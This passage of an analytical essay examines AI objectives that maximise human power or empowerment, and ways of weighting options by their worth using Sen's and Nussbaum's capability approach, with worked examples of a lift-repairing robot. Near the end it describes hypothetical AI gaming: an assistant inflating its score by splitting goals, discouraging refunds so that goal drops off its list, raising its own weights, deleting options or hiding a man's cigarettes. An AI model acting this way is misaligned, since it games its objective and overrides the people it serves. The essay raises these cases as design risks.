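*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*) *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

Here *p*(*g*) is the robot's current probability that the person has goal *g*. If all 19 goals are equally likely, the sum is 3/19 with the lift and 16/19 with the lamp, so the ranking matches the neutral one. If the robot becomes certain that the woman wants to see her sister, the sum is 1 with the lift and 0 with the lamp. By adjusting how quickly the robot learns and forgets, a designer could place it anywhere between an agent that only empowers people and an assistant that infers what its user wants and helps her get it.

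Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' interpretation of individual power shows how close weighting options by their worth is to the neutral measure. If *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ is the chance that someone with goal *g* succeeds, and there are *N* goals, then individual power is log₂ *N* plus the logarithm of the chance that a person succeeds when every goal is equally likely to be hers. The neutral robot does not assume that her goals are equally likely, but its score is the same as if it did.

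The expected value has the same form as the formula with worth weights, and the arithmetic is identical if the weights add up to 1. But the weights in the expected value are probabilities that the woman wants something, not measures of how much it matters that she can have it. Suppose the lift has been broken for four years. She no longer asks about the library, she turns down a neighbour's offer to carry her downstairs, and she spends her evenings changing the colours on her television screen. If the robot assigns a 90% probability to her wanting the colours, it will install the lamp.

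A careful robot would not treat her staying upstairs as evidence of what she wants, since she couldn't leave. Turning down the neighbour is better evidence, because she could have said yes. Perhaps she refused because she hates being carried, and a more perceptive robot would work that out. But she may also have stopped wanting to go out because she couldn't, as people with adaptive preferences do. The robot's belief about what she wants would then be accurate, so better inference would not correct its choice.

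Probability weights and worth weights also differ for people whose preferences nobody would question. Most people seldom need a clinic but choose how to light a room every evening. Suppose that on a typical evening the woman has a 2% chance of wanting to go to each of the three places and a 94% chance of wanting one of the colours. The lamp then scores 0.94 and the lift 0.06. A designer could multiply each probability by a worth weight, much as in Kreps's rule for valuing menus. The lift would then score higher if each place were worth more than about 16 times as much as a colour.

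### Empowerment over chosen features

A designer who prefers empowerment can decide which features of a state are valuable and measure control over those alone:

*E* = max I(*A*ⁿ; φ(*S*ₜ₊ₙ))

The function φ keeps the chosen features and discards the rest. If it keeps the woman's location and discards the colour of her light, the lift gives her 1.58 bits and the lamp gives her none. The score can never exceed ordinary empowerment, because discarding features cannot add information.

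This is the formula Klyubin and colleagues published in 2005, with φ as the sensor, except that here someone chooses the sensor based on the worth of the options. Salge and Polani give similar advice about a robot's sensors.

This design corrects the case of the seven switches and four doors. If φ records which room the woman is in and ignores the switches, working doors give her 2.32 bits and working switches give her none. The design does not help with crossed wires, because a lift that reliably took her to the library when she pressed the clinic button, and to the clinic when she pressed the library button, would still score 1.58 bits.

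φ also either keeps a feature or drops it entirely. If the woman were a photographer who worked with coloured light, the lamp would still count for nothing. Within a feature that φ keeps, all differences count equally, so a lift that served five storerooms in the basement would score higher than one that served the clinic, the library and her sister's flat.

A milder version would measure empowerment separately for each feature and take a weighted sum. The lift would then score higher if a bit of control over the light were worth less than 0.40 times as much as a bit of control over her location. This limit is about twice the limit of 3/16 for a single colour, because the weights now apply to bits instead of goals.

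### Thresholds first

Weights cannot express Nussbaum's ban on trading one central capability for another, because enough colours will eventually outweigh the clinic at any weight above zero. A constraint can:

maximise *I*(*s*) subject to *K*ⱼ(*s*) ≥ θⱼ for every central capability *j*

Here *K*ⱼ measures how secure a central capability is, and θⱼ is its threshold. Suppose the threshold for bodily health requires a goal-attainment capability of at least 0.9 for reaching the clinic. If the robot only installs the lamp, that capability is zero, so it must repair the lift first, even if the lamp has a million colours. Once the lift works, the robot goes back to maximising neutral individual power and installs the lamp next.

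Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that could pursue a task other than maximising people's power, such as helping its user, as long as it did not expect their power, added up over the future, to fall below what it would be if today's level continued. This constraint sets a minimum for power in general, whereas the thresholds here protect particular capabilities and let the AI maximise power once they are met.

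They also warn that a constraint on power may be impossible to satisfy. The same problem may arise with thresholds. If the robot can restore access to the clinic or to the sister's flat but not both, and the woman is entitled to both, neither action is allowed. The robot then needs a further rule, such as choosing the smaller total shortfall, but adding up shortfalls in health and affiliation requires the weights that the thresholds were meant to avoid. Nussbaum would say that the woman is wronged either way, which may be true but doesn't settle which access the robot should restore.

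A sharp threshold can also produce odd choices. For example, the robot would have to choose a repair that gives the woman a 0.90 chance of reaching the clinic and no access to the other two places over one that gives her a 0.89 chance of reaching the clinic and certain access to the other two.

Above the thresholds, the objective still counts goals without weighing their worth. Suppose a goods lift already takes her to the clinic, and no threshold covers the library or her sister. Repairing the main lift gives her three attainable goals, and installing the lamp gives her 17, so the robot installs the lamp. Nussbaum's list includes affiliation and the use of the senses, imagination and thought, so a designer who followed all of it would have reason to protect her access to the library and her sister. But someone would still have to decide whether the minimum includes being able to visit a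 sister or whether telephoning her is enough.

### Acting only where the weights agree

Sen's method of ranking lives with ranges of weights suggests a design that does not require exact weights. Let *W* be the set of all weightings that the people concerned still consider reasonable. State *s* ranks at least as high as state *s*′ when

Σ *w*(*g*) *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ ≥ Σ *w*(*g*) *C*(*s*′, *g*)^ζ for every *w* in *W*

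If everyone agrees that a colour is worth between 0.05 and 0.1 of a place, the lamp's total is between 0.8 and 1.6, and the lift's total of 3 is always higher. If the range is 0.05 to 0.25, the lamp's total is between 0.8 and 4, which could be above or below 3, so the two jobs can't be ranked.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which analyses how an AI adviser can erode a person's control, compares several measures of power and finds a similar limit in ranking by dominance. Many pairs are incomparable, so the ranking alone cannot give every state a single score. An optimiser that requires such scores therefore also needs a rule for the incomparable pairs.

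The obvious rule, which lets the robot choose either of two unranked options, can leave people worse off after several choices. Suppose the lift is working and the weight of a colour lies between 0.05 and 0.25. The robot exchanges the lift for the lamp, since neither ranks higher. Later it exchanges the lamp for a lift that stops only at the clinic and the sister's flat. This is also allowed, because the new lift's total of 2 lies between the lamp's lowest and highest possible totals, 0.8 and 4. After both exchanges, the woman has lost access to the library and gained nothing in return.

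A robot could avoid this by remembering what she had before and refusing any series of exchanges that would leave her worse off than that. It could also make a change only if the change is better under every weighting. This second rule doesn't help while the lift is broken, because both jobs are better than doing nothing and the robot still has to choose between them, though it could ask her which to do.

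### When does an AI system benefit someone?

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) is the most developed formal application of Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to AI. London and Heidari try to specify when an AI system really helps a person and when an apparent benefit is trivial or conceals a wrong. They start from the person's capability set, *Q*, and pick out two parts of it.

*Q*\*, her real freedom, contains the combinations of functionings that keep her at or above a minimum level of every fundamental capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as an example. *M*, her set of maximal life plans, contains the available combinations that no other available combination beats according to her own considered values. London and Heidari represent those values as separate scores, perhaps one for career and one for family life, and rank combinations by dominance, so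 many pairs are unranked, as in the design with ranges of weights.

London and Heidari give two conditions that any morally permissible interaction must meet:

1. It must not empty *Q*\*. A person who could live above all the minimum levels must still be able to.
2. For every plan in *M*, there must afterwards be an available combination that is at least as good by her own values.

An action must meet both conditions, but one that does may still be wrong. The first condition is weak, since an action that left only one acceptable life out of thousands would pass. The second makes up for much of this weakness. A robot could close a café the woman would never visit, but not the library if reading there was part of one of her best plans and nothing else served that plan as well.

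A benefit is meaningful if the action also improves either the person's real freedom, above all by lifting her over a minimum level, or her maximal life plans. An action that merely gives her options she happens to prefer is a weak benefit. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that saves people from reaching for their phones to play music. The lamp would usually be a weak benefit too, though it could be a meaningful one for the photographer. The lift is a meaningful benefit to the woman if seeing her sister is part of a life she values.

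Their model also separates a person's considered values, *v*, which reflect her informed view of a good life, from her passing preferences, *u*, which may not. A robot learning from behaviour would confuse the two. For example, someone who sends angry emails when drunk acts on *u* against *v*. Worth weights based on *v* would be her own, so they need not impose anyone else's idea of a good life. But her considered values may be adaptive too. *Q*\* gives some protection against this, because its minimum levels do not depend on what she values.

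### Ways of going wrong

London and Heidari use the model to define five kinds of wrong. One of their examples, in which a relative installs a monitoring system for an older person, also applies to the lift. If the woman's son pays for the repair and has the lift send him reports of her trips because he cares more about her safety than her privacy, while she puts privacy first, that is unjustified paternalism. If he threatens to stop doing her shopping unless she accepts the reports, it is coercion, and if he hides them from her, it is deception. If the building's owner sells the records for profit without regard to her plans, it is exploitation. Domination is the general case, in which someone has enough power over her choices to get what they want regardless of what she values.

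A robot that scored only her access to the three places would rate all these repairs the same, even if it weighted the places by worth. A designer could account for the loss of privacy by adding goals such as visiting her sister unobserved. The threat would be harder to account for this way, because the wrong lies in how the son gets her agreement.

Paternalism is sometimes justified. In a case London and Heidari adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a man distracted by conversation boards a downtown train when he means to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. London and Heidari consider this acceptable because the friend knows what the man would choose, the man is unaware of his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off is proportionate, whereas stopping the whole train would not be. A robot that overrode the woman's request for a lamp would not meet these conditions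 if it could have told her about the lift instead.

### What an optimiser would still need

London and Heidari classify actions but don't score them, so their model doesn't usually identify the best of several actions that would benefit someone meaningfully. They leave others to set the minimum levels and decide how to measure them. The model treats a combination of functionings as either available or unavailable, so it can't represent a lift that works four days in five. They also set aside changes in a person's values and the question of whose interests come first when an AI system affects several people.

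The definition of an improvement would also need repair before a computer could use it. London and Heidari call a set of options improved if every old option has a new one at least as good, and some new option is better than some old one. Read literally, this definition can count an action that changes nothing as an improvement, because one option in a set is often already better than another. And if the woman starts below the minimum for health, *Q*\* is empty, so there is no old option for a new one to be better than. Restoring her access to the clinic then does not count as improving her real freedom, although London and Heidari call such benefits the most significant. Both faults disappear if the second condition instead requires a new option that no old option equals or betters. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and do not intend anyone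 to automate their criteria at present.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use Nussbaum's list for auditing AI systems, mainly medical ones. They ask which conversion factors a system's designers assume people have. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used American program that estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending indicates need only among people who can get care, so the program worked well for patients with insurance, steady incomes and clinics nearby, and overlooked others.

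Ratti and Graves propose an audit in four steps. The developers document how they built the system, and software then searches the documents for places where conversion factors matter. Ethicists or social scientists study those places and then discuss changes with the developers. In their example, a program selects diabetic patients to receive nutritious meals. An audit might reveal an assumption that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, or show that the developers left out poorly scanned medical records, which may come from the poorest districts.

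For a robot that computes individual power, an audit like this would mainly correct the estimates of what people can attain, not the weights. Suppose the clinic has a step at its entrance, so the woman cannot get inside even after the lift is repaired. The robot could not detect that mistake from any worth weight. Once it is corrected, her total falls from 3 to 2, and the repair no longer meets the threshold for health.

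Ratti and Graves give no objective function. They follow Nussbaum in ruling out trade-offs among the ten capabilities, and accept that it is unclear where her thresholds lie. They suggest that minimum standards of care, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, could make an optimisation problem easier to handle. Such a standard would be a constraint like the one in the design with thresholds, but it doesn't specify what to do when there aren't enough meals.

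### Asking people what they value

Other recent proposals would have AI systems learn what people value without relying on a fixed list. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and fads. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or under pressure, and their preference ranking would look the same either way. Written principles such as "be helpful" can be too vague. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, that principle does not settle whether helping means giving the answers, refusing or explaining the ideas.

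Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which record what a value is about and how it relates to others, without deciding which values people should hold. Their main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing. Some people who began by citing the Bible ended by describing chances for the girl to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the method combines their judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

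Heitzig and Potham object that a values-based approach needs even stronger assumptions about how well an AI system understands meaning, though Heitzig also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*. The objection is weaker now that language models can conduct such interviews. Heitzig and Potham also rely on the models' understanding, since they hope to derive the goal family from what language models have learned about human goals. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical. They also leave open how to tell whether an AI system is helping people think through their values or manipulating them.

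*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI systems should actively support human flourishing. It draws on several theories of a good life, including those based on pleasure, satisfied desires, virtue and a list of things good in themselves, and it recommends combining them instead of choosing one. A designer could derive a set of weights from each theory and have the robot act where they agree. They would not always agree, since a theory based on pleasure might favour the lamp if the woman enjoyed it every evening and found the library dull.

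Moral Graph Elicitation produces comparisons between values, but a robot may also need their relative weights. Suppose everyone in the building agrees that reaching any of the three places matters more than having any particular colour of light. If each place has a weight of 1, a colour could have any weight from 0 to just under 1. The lamp's 16 colours could then total anything from 0 to nearly 16, which may be less or more than the places' total of 3. To settle the comparison, the residents would have to say how much more a place matters. It might be easier to ask the woman whether she would rather be able to reach the three places or choose among the 16 colours, because then no colour would need its own weight.

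## What would weighting options by worth cost?

Choosing between the lift and the lamp required nineteen goals and simple arithmetic. A robot in a real building would need far more computing time and knowledge, and its mistakes would affect people who may never have agreed to its weights.

Neutral empowerment takes a great deal of computation, even though nobody has to judge what each option is worth.

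### Computing empowerment

When each action has one certain result, a computer can find empowerment by counting the states an agent can reach. When chance plays a part, it has to search for the pattern of actions that carries the most information. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. Salge and colleagues describe it as a loop:

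1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, calculate in bits how far its results differ from the average results of all the actions.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of that number, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the average of the numbers from step 2 settles down. That average is the empowerment.

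The traveller who has to choose a platform before the announcement can either set out, which gets her to town half the time, or stay at home. The two platforms work alike, so setting out counts as one action. When the two actions are equally likely, staying at home scores 0.42 bits and setting out scores 0.21, because its result is less certain. The algorithm lowers the probability of setting out from 0.50 to 0.46, then to 0.44, and eventually to 0.40. At that point both actions score 0.32 bits, which is her empowerment.

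The algorithm reliably finds the maximum, but it can take a long time. *MOSAIC* (2024), a paper on detecting text written by AI, gives the amount of computation as the number of rounds times the number of inputs times the number of outputs. For empowerment, the inputs are whole sequences of actions. With five actions and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, sequences. If an agent moves around a slippery floor of 200 tiles, each round covers about 2 billion pairs of a sequence and a tile. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which simulates an agent searching for food on a small grid, reports that the algorithm typically needed about 50 rounds. With 50 rounds, one starting tile on the slippery floor would take about 98 billion calculations, and an eleventh step would multiply that by five.

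According to the same paper, empowerment has no recursive shortcut. Knowing the empowerment of the next state doesn't help compute that of the current one, so the computer has to start again for every state.

If nobody ever slips, a program can save work by discarding the route after each step and keeping only a list of the tiles reached. This doesn't work on a slippery floor, because two routes that usually end on the same tile may lead to different tiles when someone slips.

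Trying a random sample of sequences saves time but can miss important outcomes. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) discusses an earlier experiment with 12 choices at each of 15 steps, or about 15 quadrillion sequences. If only a few of them cross a narrow bridge, the sample may include none of those few, and the estimate then leaves out everything on the far side.

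### Cheaper estimates

Most recent methods train neural networks instead of listing sequences. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one approach, which trains a model to predict which action an agent took from the states before and after it. If the predictions are good, the action must have affected the later state. Suppose the woman with the faulty two-button box presses each button half the time. If the model uses the correct probability that the lamp is right, nine in ten, the estimate is 0.53 bits, which is correct. If the model uses seven in ten, the estimate is only 0.36 bits. These estimates are lower bounds, so on average a badly trained model understates the agent's influence.

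*Scaling Empowered Agents* applies a similar idea to long stretches of behaviour. An agent learns a set of skills, each a different way of acting, while a network predicts from later states which skill the agent used. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the estimated empowerment of the state where the skills began. A second policy then steers the agent towards states with high estimates. In Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, the agent learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear, without being rewarded for either.

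Garg and colleagues estimate empowerment from recordings of past behaviour, without new trials. This would suit a robot that works with people, since asking them to demonstrate every skill would be impractical. Garg and colleagues warn that estimates based on an agent's present behaviour can greatly underestimate what the agent could do.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that small changes to a robot's motors have proportional effects on where its body ends up, which lets a computer calculate the channel capacity directly. Unlike earlier controllers of this type, the method doesn't require information about how those effects change from one position to the next. In simulation, a hopping robot that had fallen over got itself into a stable crouch without being told to recover. The assumption is accurate only close to the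 robot's planned movement, so it would be of little use for estimating what a person could do over the next year.

These methods make empowerment usable in much larger worlds, but their estimates are less reliable. A lower bound may be close to the true value in one state and far below it in another, so a robot that compares the two bounds may choose the wrong state.

### What weights add to the computation

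Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment capabilities have a recursive shortcut. For each goal, the computer works backwards from the last step, so every figure is an average of figures it already has. Suppose each of the five actions on the slippery floor can lead to five different tiles. Ten steps then take 200 tiles × 10 steps × 5 actions × 5 outcomes = 50,000 small calculations for one goal. If every tile is a possible goal, the total is 10 million, which covers all 200 starting tiles. An eleventh step adds a tenth to the work instead of multiplying it by five.

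The shortcut also has limits. The number of states doubles with every door that may be open or shut, so a building with 20 doors has more than a million states for each position of the person in it. The robot also has to work out its future behaviour and what people can attain together, because each depends on the other. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot first learn how people would pursue each goal, and then learn its own policy and people's power. They expected the first stage to converge reliably but were less sure that the second would.

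Heitzig and Potham tested the method on a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the cell she wanted to reach. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This is good evidence that the method works on a small scale. They leave methods for larger worlds to a later paper.

Once a robot has calculated the goal-attainment capabilities, weighting them takes little extra computation. If it scores all 200 tiles at each of the ten steps, applying 200 weights adds 400,000 multiplications to the 10 million calculations, or 4%. Weights can also save work, since a goal with a weight of zero needs no calculation. If only three places on the floor matter, the computer works backwards three times instead of 200.

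Weights can cause trouble when the robot has too many goals to check and relies on a random sample. Suppose one goal has a weight of 1,000 and another thousand goals have a weight of 1 each. A random sample of 50 goals will miss the important one 95% of the time, even though it carries half the total weight. Sampling goals in proportion to their weights fixes this and takes almost no extra computation.

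Heitzig and Potham's alternative, in which every state is a goal, avoids adding up goals altogether. If each state can be reached by only one route, the score follows from the scores of the next states:

2^*I*(*s*) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ *p*(*s*′)^ζ 2^*I*(*s*′)

Here *p*(*s*′) is the probability that the person gets to *s*′ next if she tries to, and the 1 counts the present state as a goal she has attained. Replacing the 1 with a weight for the present state's worth would give a weighted measure, and the only extra computation would be looking up that weight. However, somebody would have to supply a weight for every state, which would require much more knowledge than the unweighted measure does.

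Using ranges of weights takes only slightly more computation when a robot compares two situations. If each goal has its own range, the worst case for a situation gives every goal either its lowest or its highest weight, so one extra sum is enough. Measuring empowerment over chosen features saves less computation. If the sensor records only which of four rooms someone is in, each round processes 39 million pairs instead of 2 billion, but the number of action sequences still grows fivefold with every step.

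Weighting options by worth therefore adds little computation for objectives built on goals. Most of the computation goes into predicting what people could attain, which a neutral version of the same objective also requires.

### What the robot would have to know

Before a robot can apply a weight to visiting a sister, it has to recognise a visit to a sister. Experiments in the game Crafter show how far current research is from this. The game describes each situation with 1,345 numbers, and the researchers measured the agent's control over only those that list what it carries. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent that can control its health can also make itself ill. In another test, they measured control only over the position of a ball. They could make these choices because somebody had already labelled the numbers, whereas a camera in a woman's flat supplies no number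 for whether she is welcome at her sister's.

The omission of health also shows a problem with adding worth to empowerment. An objective that rewards control over bodily health, which is second on Nussbaum's list, also rewards the ability to become ill. An objective built on goals avoids this because a designer can give being healthy a large weight and being ill a weight of zero.

A robot also needs a model of how people act. Heitzig and Potham suggest one in which a person acts partly from habit and partly by choosing the better action with limited accuracy, and expects other people to follow social norms. They warn that training might produce a convenient but false model, which would lead the robot into "wishful thinking". The neutral version of their measure needs the same model, so weighting adds the need for weights but not the need for this model.

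### A precedent in poverty statistics

Governments and international bodies have quantified parts of Sen's approach for decades. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011), by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, sets out the best-developed method for counting several kinds of deprivation at once. Since 2010, the United Nations Development Programme and a research centre at Oxford have used it for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index.

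The index covers three dimensions with equal weight and divides each dimension's weight equally among its indicators:

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

Each indicator has a minimum standard. For example, a household falls short on schooling if nobody old enough has completed six years. A household's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators it falls short on, and everyone in a household that scores at least 1/3 counts as poor. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. In a village of ten where four people are poor, with scores of 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, the index is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. If one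 of the four then loses access to clean water, the number of poor people stays the same but the index rises.

In the 2025 edition, 1.1 billion of the 6.3 billion people in the 109 countries covered were poor by this standard, or 18.3%.

The index mostly records functionings. Surveys record whether people are nourished and whether children attend school, but seldom whether they could have been or done otherwise. This matters less because the index counts people as poor only if they score at least 1/3. Someone who is fasting but lacks nothing else scores 1/6, and few people choose to go without schooling, clean water and electricity all at once. Functionings are therefore a fair substitute for capabilities when measuring severe poverty, but they would be a bad one for a robot to use in a prosperous household, where people turn down most of what they could have.

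The choice of weights can change who counts as poor. A household that falls short on all six living-standards indicators and no others scores exactly 1/3 and counts as poor. If health had half the total weight and the other two dimensions a quarter each, the same household would score 1/4 and would not count as poor. Alkire and the economist Maria Emma Santos tried weights of this kind in *Measuring Acute Poverty in the Developing World* (2014), but most comparisons between countries stayed the same.

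That result is encouraging, but countries are an easy case. A country that lacks schools usually also lacks clinics and clean water, so it ranks low under almost any weights. A robot often has to choose between two jobs that would do a household about the same amount of good, and small changes in the weights can then reverse the choice. The index also has only ten indicators, so its success supports using rough weights for short lists of serious matters, but gives no reason to think that anyone could weight thousands of everyday goals.

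### Could language models fill the gaps?

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goal family from language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about what people want. They think this would require statistics about human goals in general but no data about any particular person. They have not tested the idea. It seems likely to work for common goals, since any current model can produce a long and sensible list of things people might want to do in a block of flats. Goals that few people write about are more likely to be missing, and the robot would then give them a weight of zero without anyone having decided that it should.

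The evidence about predicting behaviour is better. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. But choices in a laboratory take seconds and have small stakes. A robot that computes individual power has to predict what a woman would do over several years if she set out to become an engineer, even if she has never considered it.

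The evidence on the weights themselves is discouraging. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out the exchange rates the choices implied. Larger models chose more consistently. But the choices of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, implied that a life in some countries was worth several times as much as a life in others. Nobody had intended this, and no single answer would have revealed it. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Newer models may do better on both counts, but a designer would have to check their weights against some other source.

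It makes more sense to use language models to interpret and explain, and to let people decide what the options are worth. A model could infer from a conversation that the broken lift cuts the woman off from her sister, or explain to her in plain words what a weight would lead the robot to do. Moral Graph Elicitation already divides the work this way.

### A robot that shortens the menu

Critics accuse theorists of paternalism for drawing up lists of capabilities. Unlike a written list, a robot that weighted options by worth would act on its weights many times a day, often without anyone noticing, and it might find that taking options away improves its score.

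Suppose a robot runs the website where a woman chooses one of ten evening classes, and she makes mistakes as often as the person in Heitzig and Potham's menu example. If all the classes count equally, ten options give her more individual power than five, so the robot keeps all ten.

Now suppose a designer gives five of the classes, including darts and astrology, a weight of 0.1. With ζ = 2, the sum in the formula for individual power is then about 2.6 for the full list and 3.5 for the five serious classes alone, because she chooses more accurately from a short list. The robot therefore deletes the other five, even though each has a positive weight and nobody has told it to discourage darts. Nussbaum's distinction between securing capabilities and pushing people into functionings doesn't prevent this, because the robot only decides which classes exist and doesn't make anyone take one.

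The danger remains even with a neutral objective. Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would give someone the means to harm herself only if it believed she most probably would not, because harm would reduce her later power. That may be right for a dangerous drug, but the same reasoning could apply to mountaineering or a hunger strike. Weights could make a robot more permissive in such cases, because if climbing mattered enough to the climber, its weight could offset the expected loss of power.

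### Errors that a strong optimiser seeks out

Every set of weights will contain errors, and a robot that searches hard for the best plan will tend to favour plans that benefit from them. Suppose 1,000 plans for a neighbourhood are equally good, and the robot's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look 32% better than it is, or 49% better if the robot searches a million plans. This does no harm if the plans really are equally good. But when they differ, the robot tends to choose plans whose worth it has overestimated, and this bias is stronger in a more capable robot that considers more plans. If thousands of households use the same system, the same mistake affects them all.

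Equal weights can also be wrong. Their one advantage is that nobody can secretly tune them to favour a particular interest, and they lose even this if someone can choose how finely to divide the goals.

The robot itself might choose the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises goal attainment can manipulate the choice of its own goal family, a problem they take up in a companion paper. For example, an assistant at an insurance company might keep its own list of what customers could want and update it from their requests. The list has four goals, and customers can attain all of them with certainty except a refund, so their individual power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the assistant splits "change my address" into ten goals, one for each kind of address, the score rises to log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, though nothing has improved for anyone. And if the assistant makes refunds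 so tiresome to request that people stop asking, that goal may drop off the list, which would then no longer show what customers had lost.

Worth weights can stop the first trick if all the versions of changing an address share one fixed weight, as the lamp's colours could. They do not stop the second trick, and they make a third possible, because an assistant that can influence its own weights could raise them for whatever it already does well. The natural defence is for other people to set the goal family and the weights before the assistant acts, and for only those people to be able to change them. The assistant then scores its plans by that list.

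### Three ways to limit the damage

A designer could set thresholds for a few central capabilities instead of using weights. Once everyone was above the thresholds, the robot would count all classes equally, so it would have no reason to delete the darts class. The designer would also need much less information, roughly what the poverty index requires instead of a weight for each of thousands of goals. But thresholds can be paternalistic too. If the robot has to keep a man's chance of staying healthy above 0.9, and his smoking would bring it below that, the robot has a reason to hide his cigarettes. To prevent this, the designer would have to base the threshold on what the man could do for his health if he chose to, not on what he is likely to do.

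Letting people set their own weights answers the charge of paternalism most directly. The woman who loves darts would give it a high weight, so the class would stay. Nobody could weight every goal separately, but if goals were sorted into ten groups, a person would only need to compare nine of them with the tenth. People who have lost hope may still give low weights to things they have stopped expecting, so this approach works better with thresholds than alone.

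When a robot serves several people, user-set weights also give them an incentive to claim that little matters to them. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining scores gives priority to whoever has least power. If a woman halves all her weights, her score drops by one bit although her life is unchanged. With the inequality parameter ξ set to 1, any improvement in her life then counts for twice as much as before. Requiring everyone's weights to add up to the same total would remove that incentive. But the total would have to cover goals people cannot attain as well as those they can, or disabled people's scores would not reflect the options they lack.

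Heitzig and Potham's own safeguard is soft maximisation, which means the robot does not always take the best-scoring action. In the simplest case, with one person and one choice, the odds in favour of an action double β times for each extra bit it offers, where β is now the robot's own setting. At β = 5, the value in their grid experiment, the robot chooses an action that scores 0.1 bits higher only 59% of the time, so small differences have little effect on its choice. But an error in the weights that doubles the total for a bad plan adds a whole bit to its score, and the robot would then choose that plan 97% of the time over an alternative with the same true score. A lower β would give more protection, but the robot would also choose the better action less often when the weights are correct.

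None of these safeguards involves asking the person. The robot could list the five highly weighted evening classes first and the rest on a second page, which would help the woman avoid mistakes and leave darts open to her. In general, a designer could use weights to choose which options a robot works to add, and require someone's consent before it takes any away. That rule would make the robot somewhat less efficient, and it would be hard to apply when adding one option means losing another, as when a robot has time to repair only one thing.
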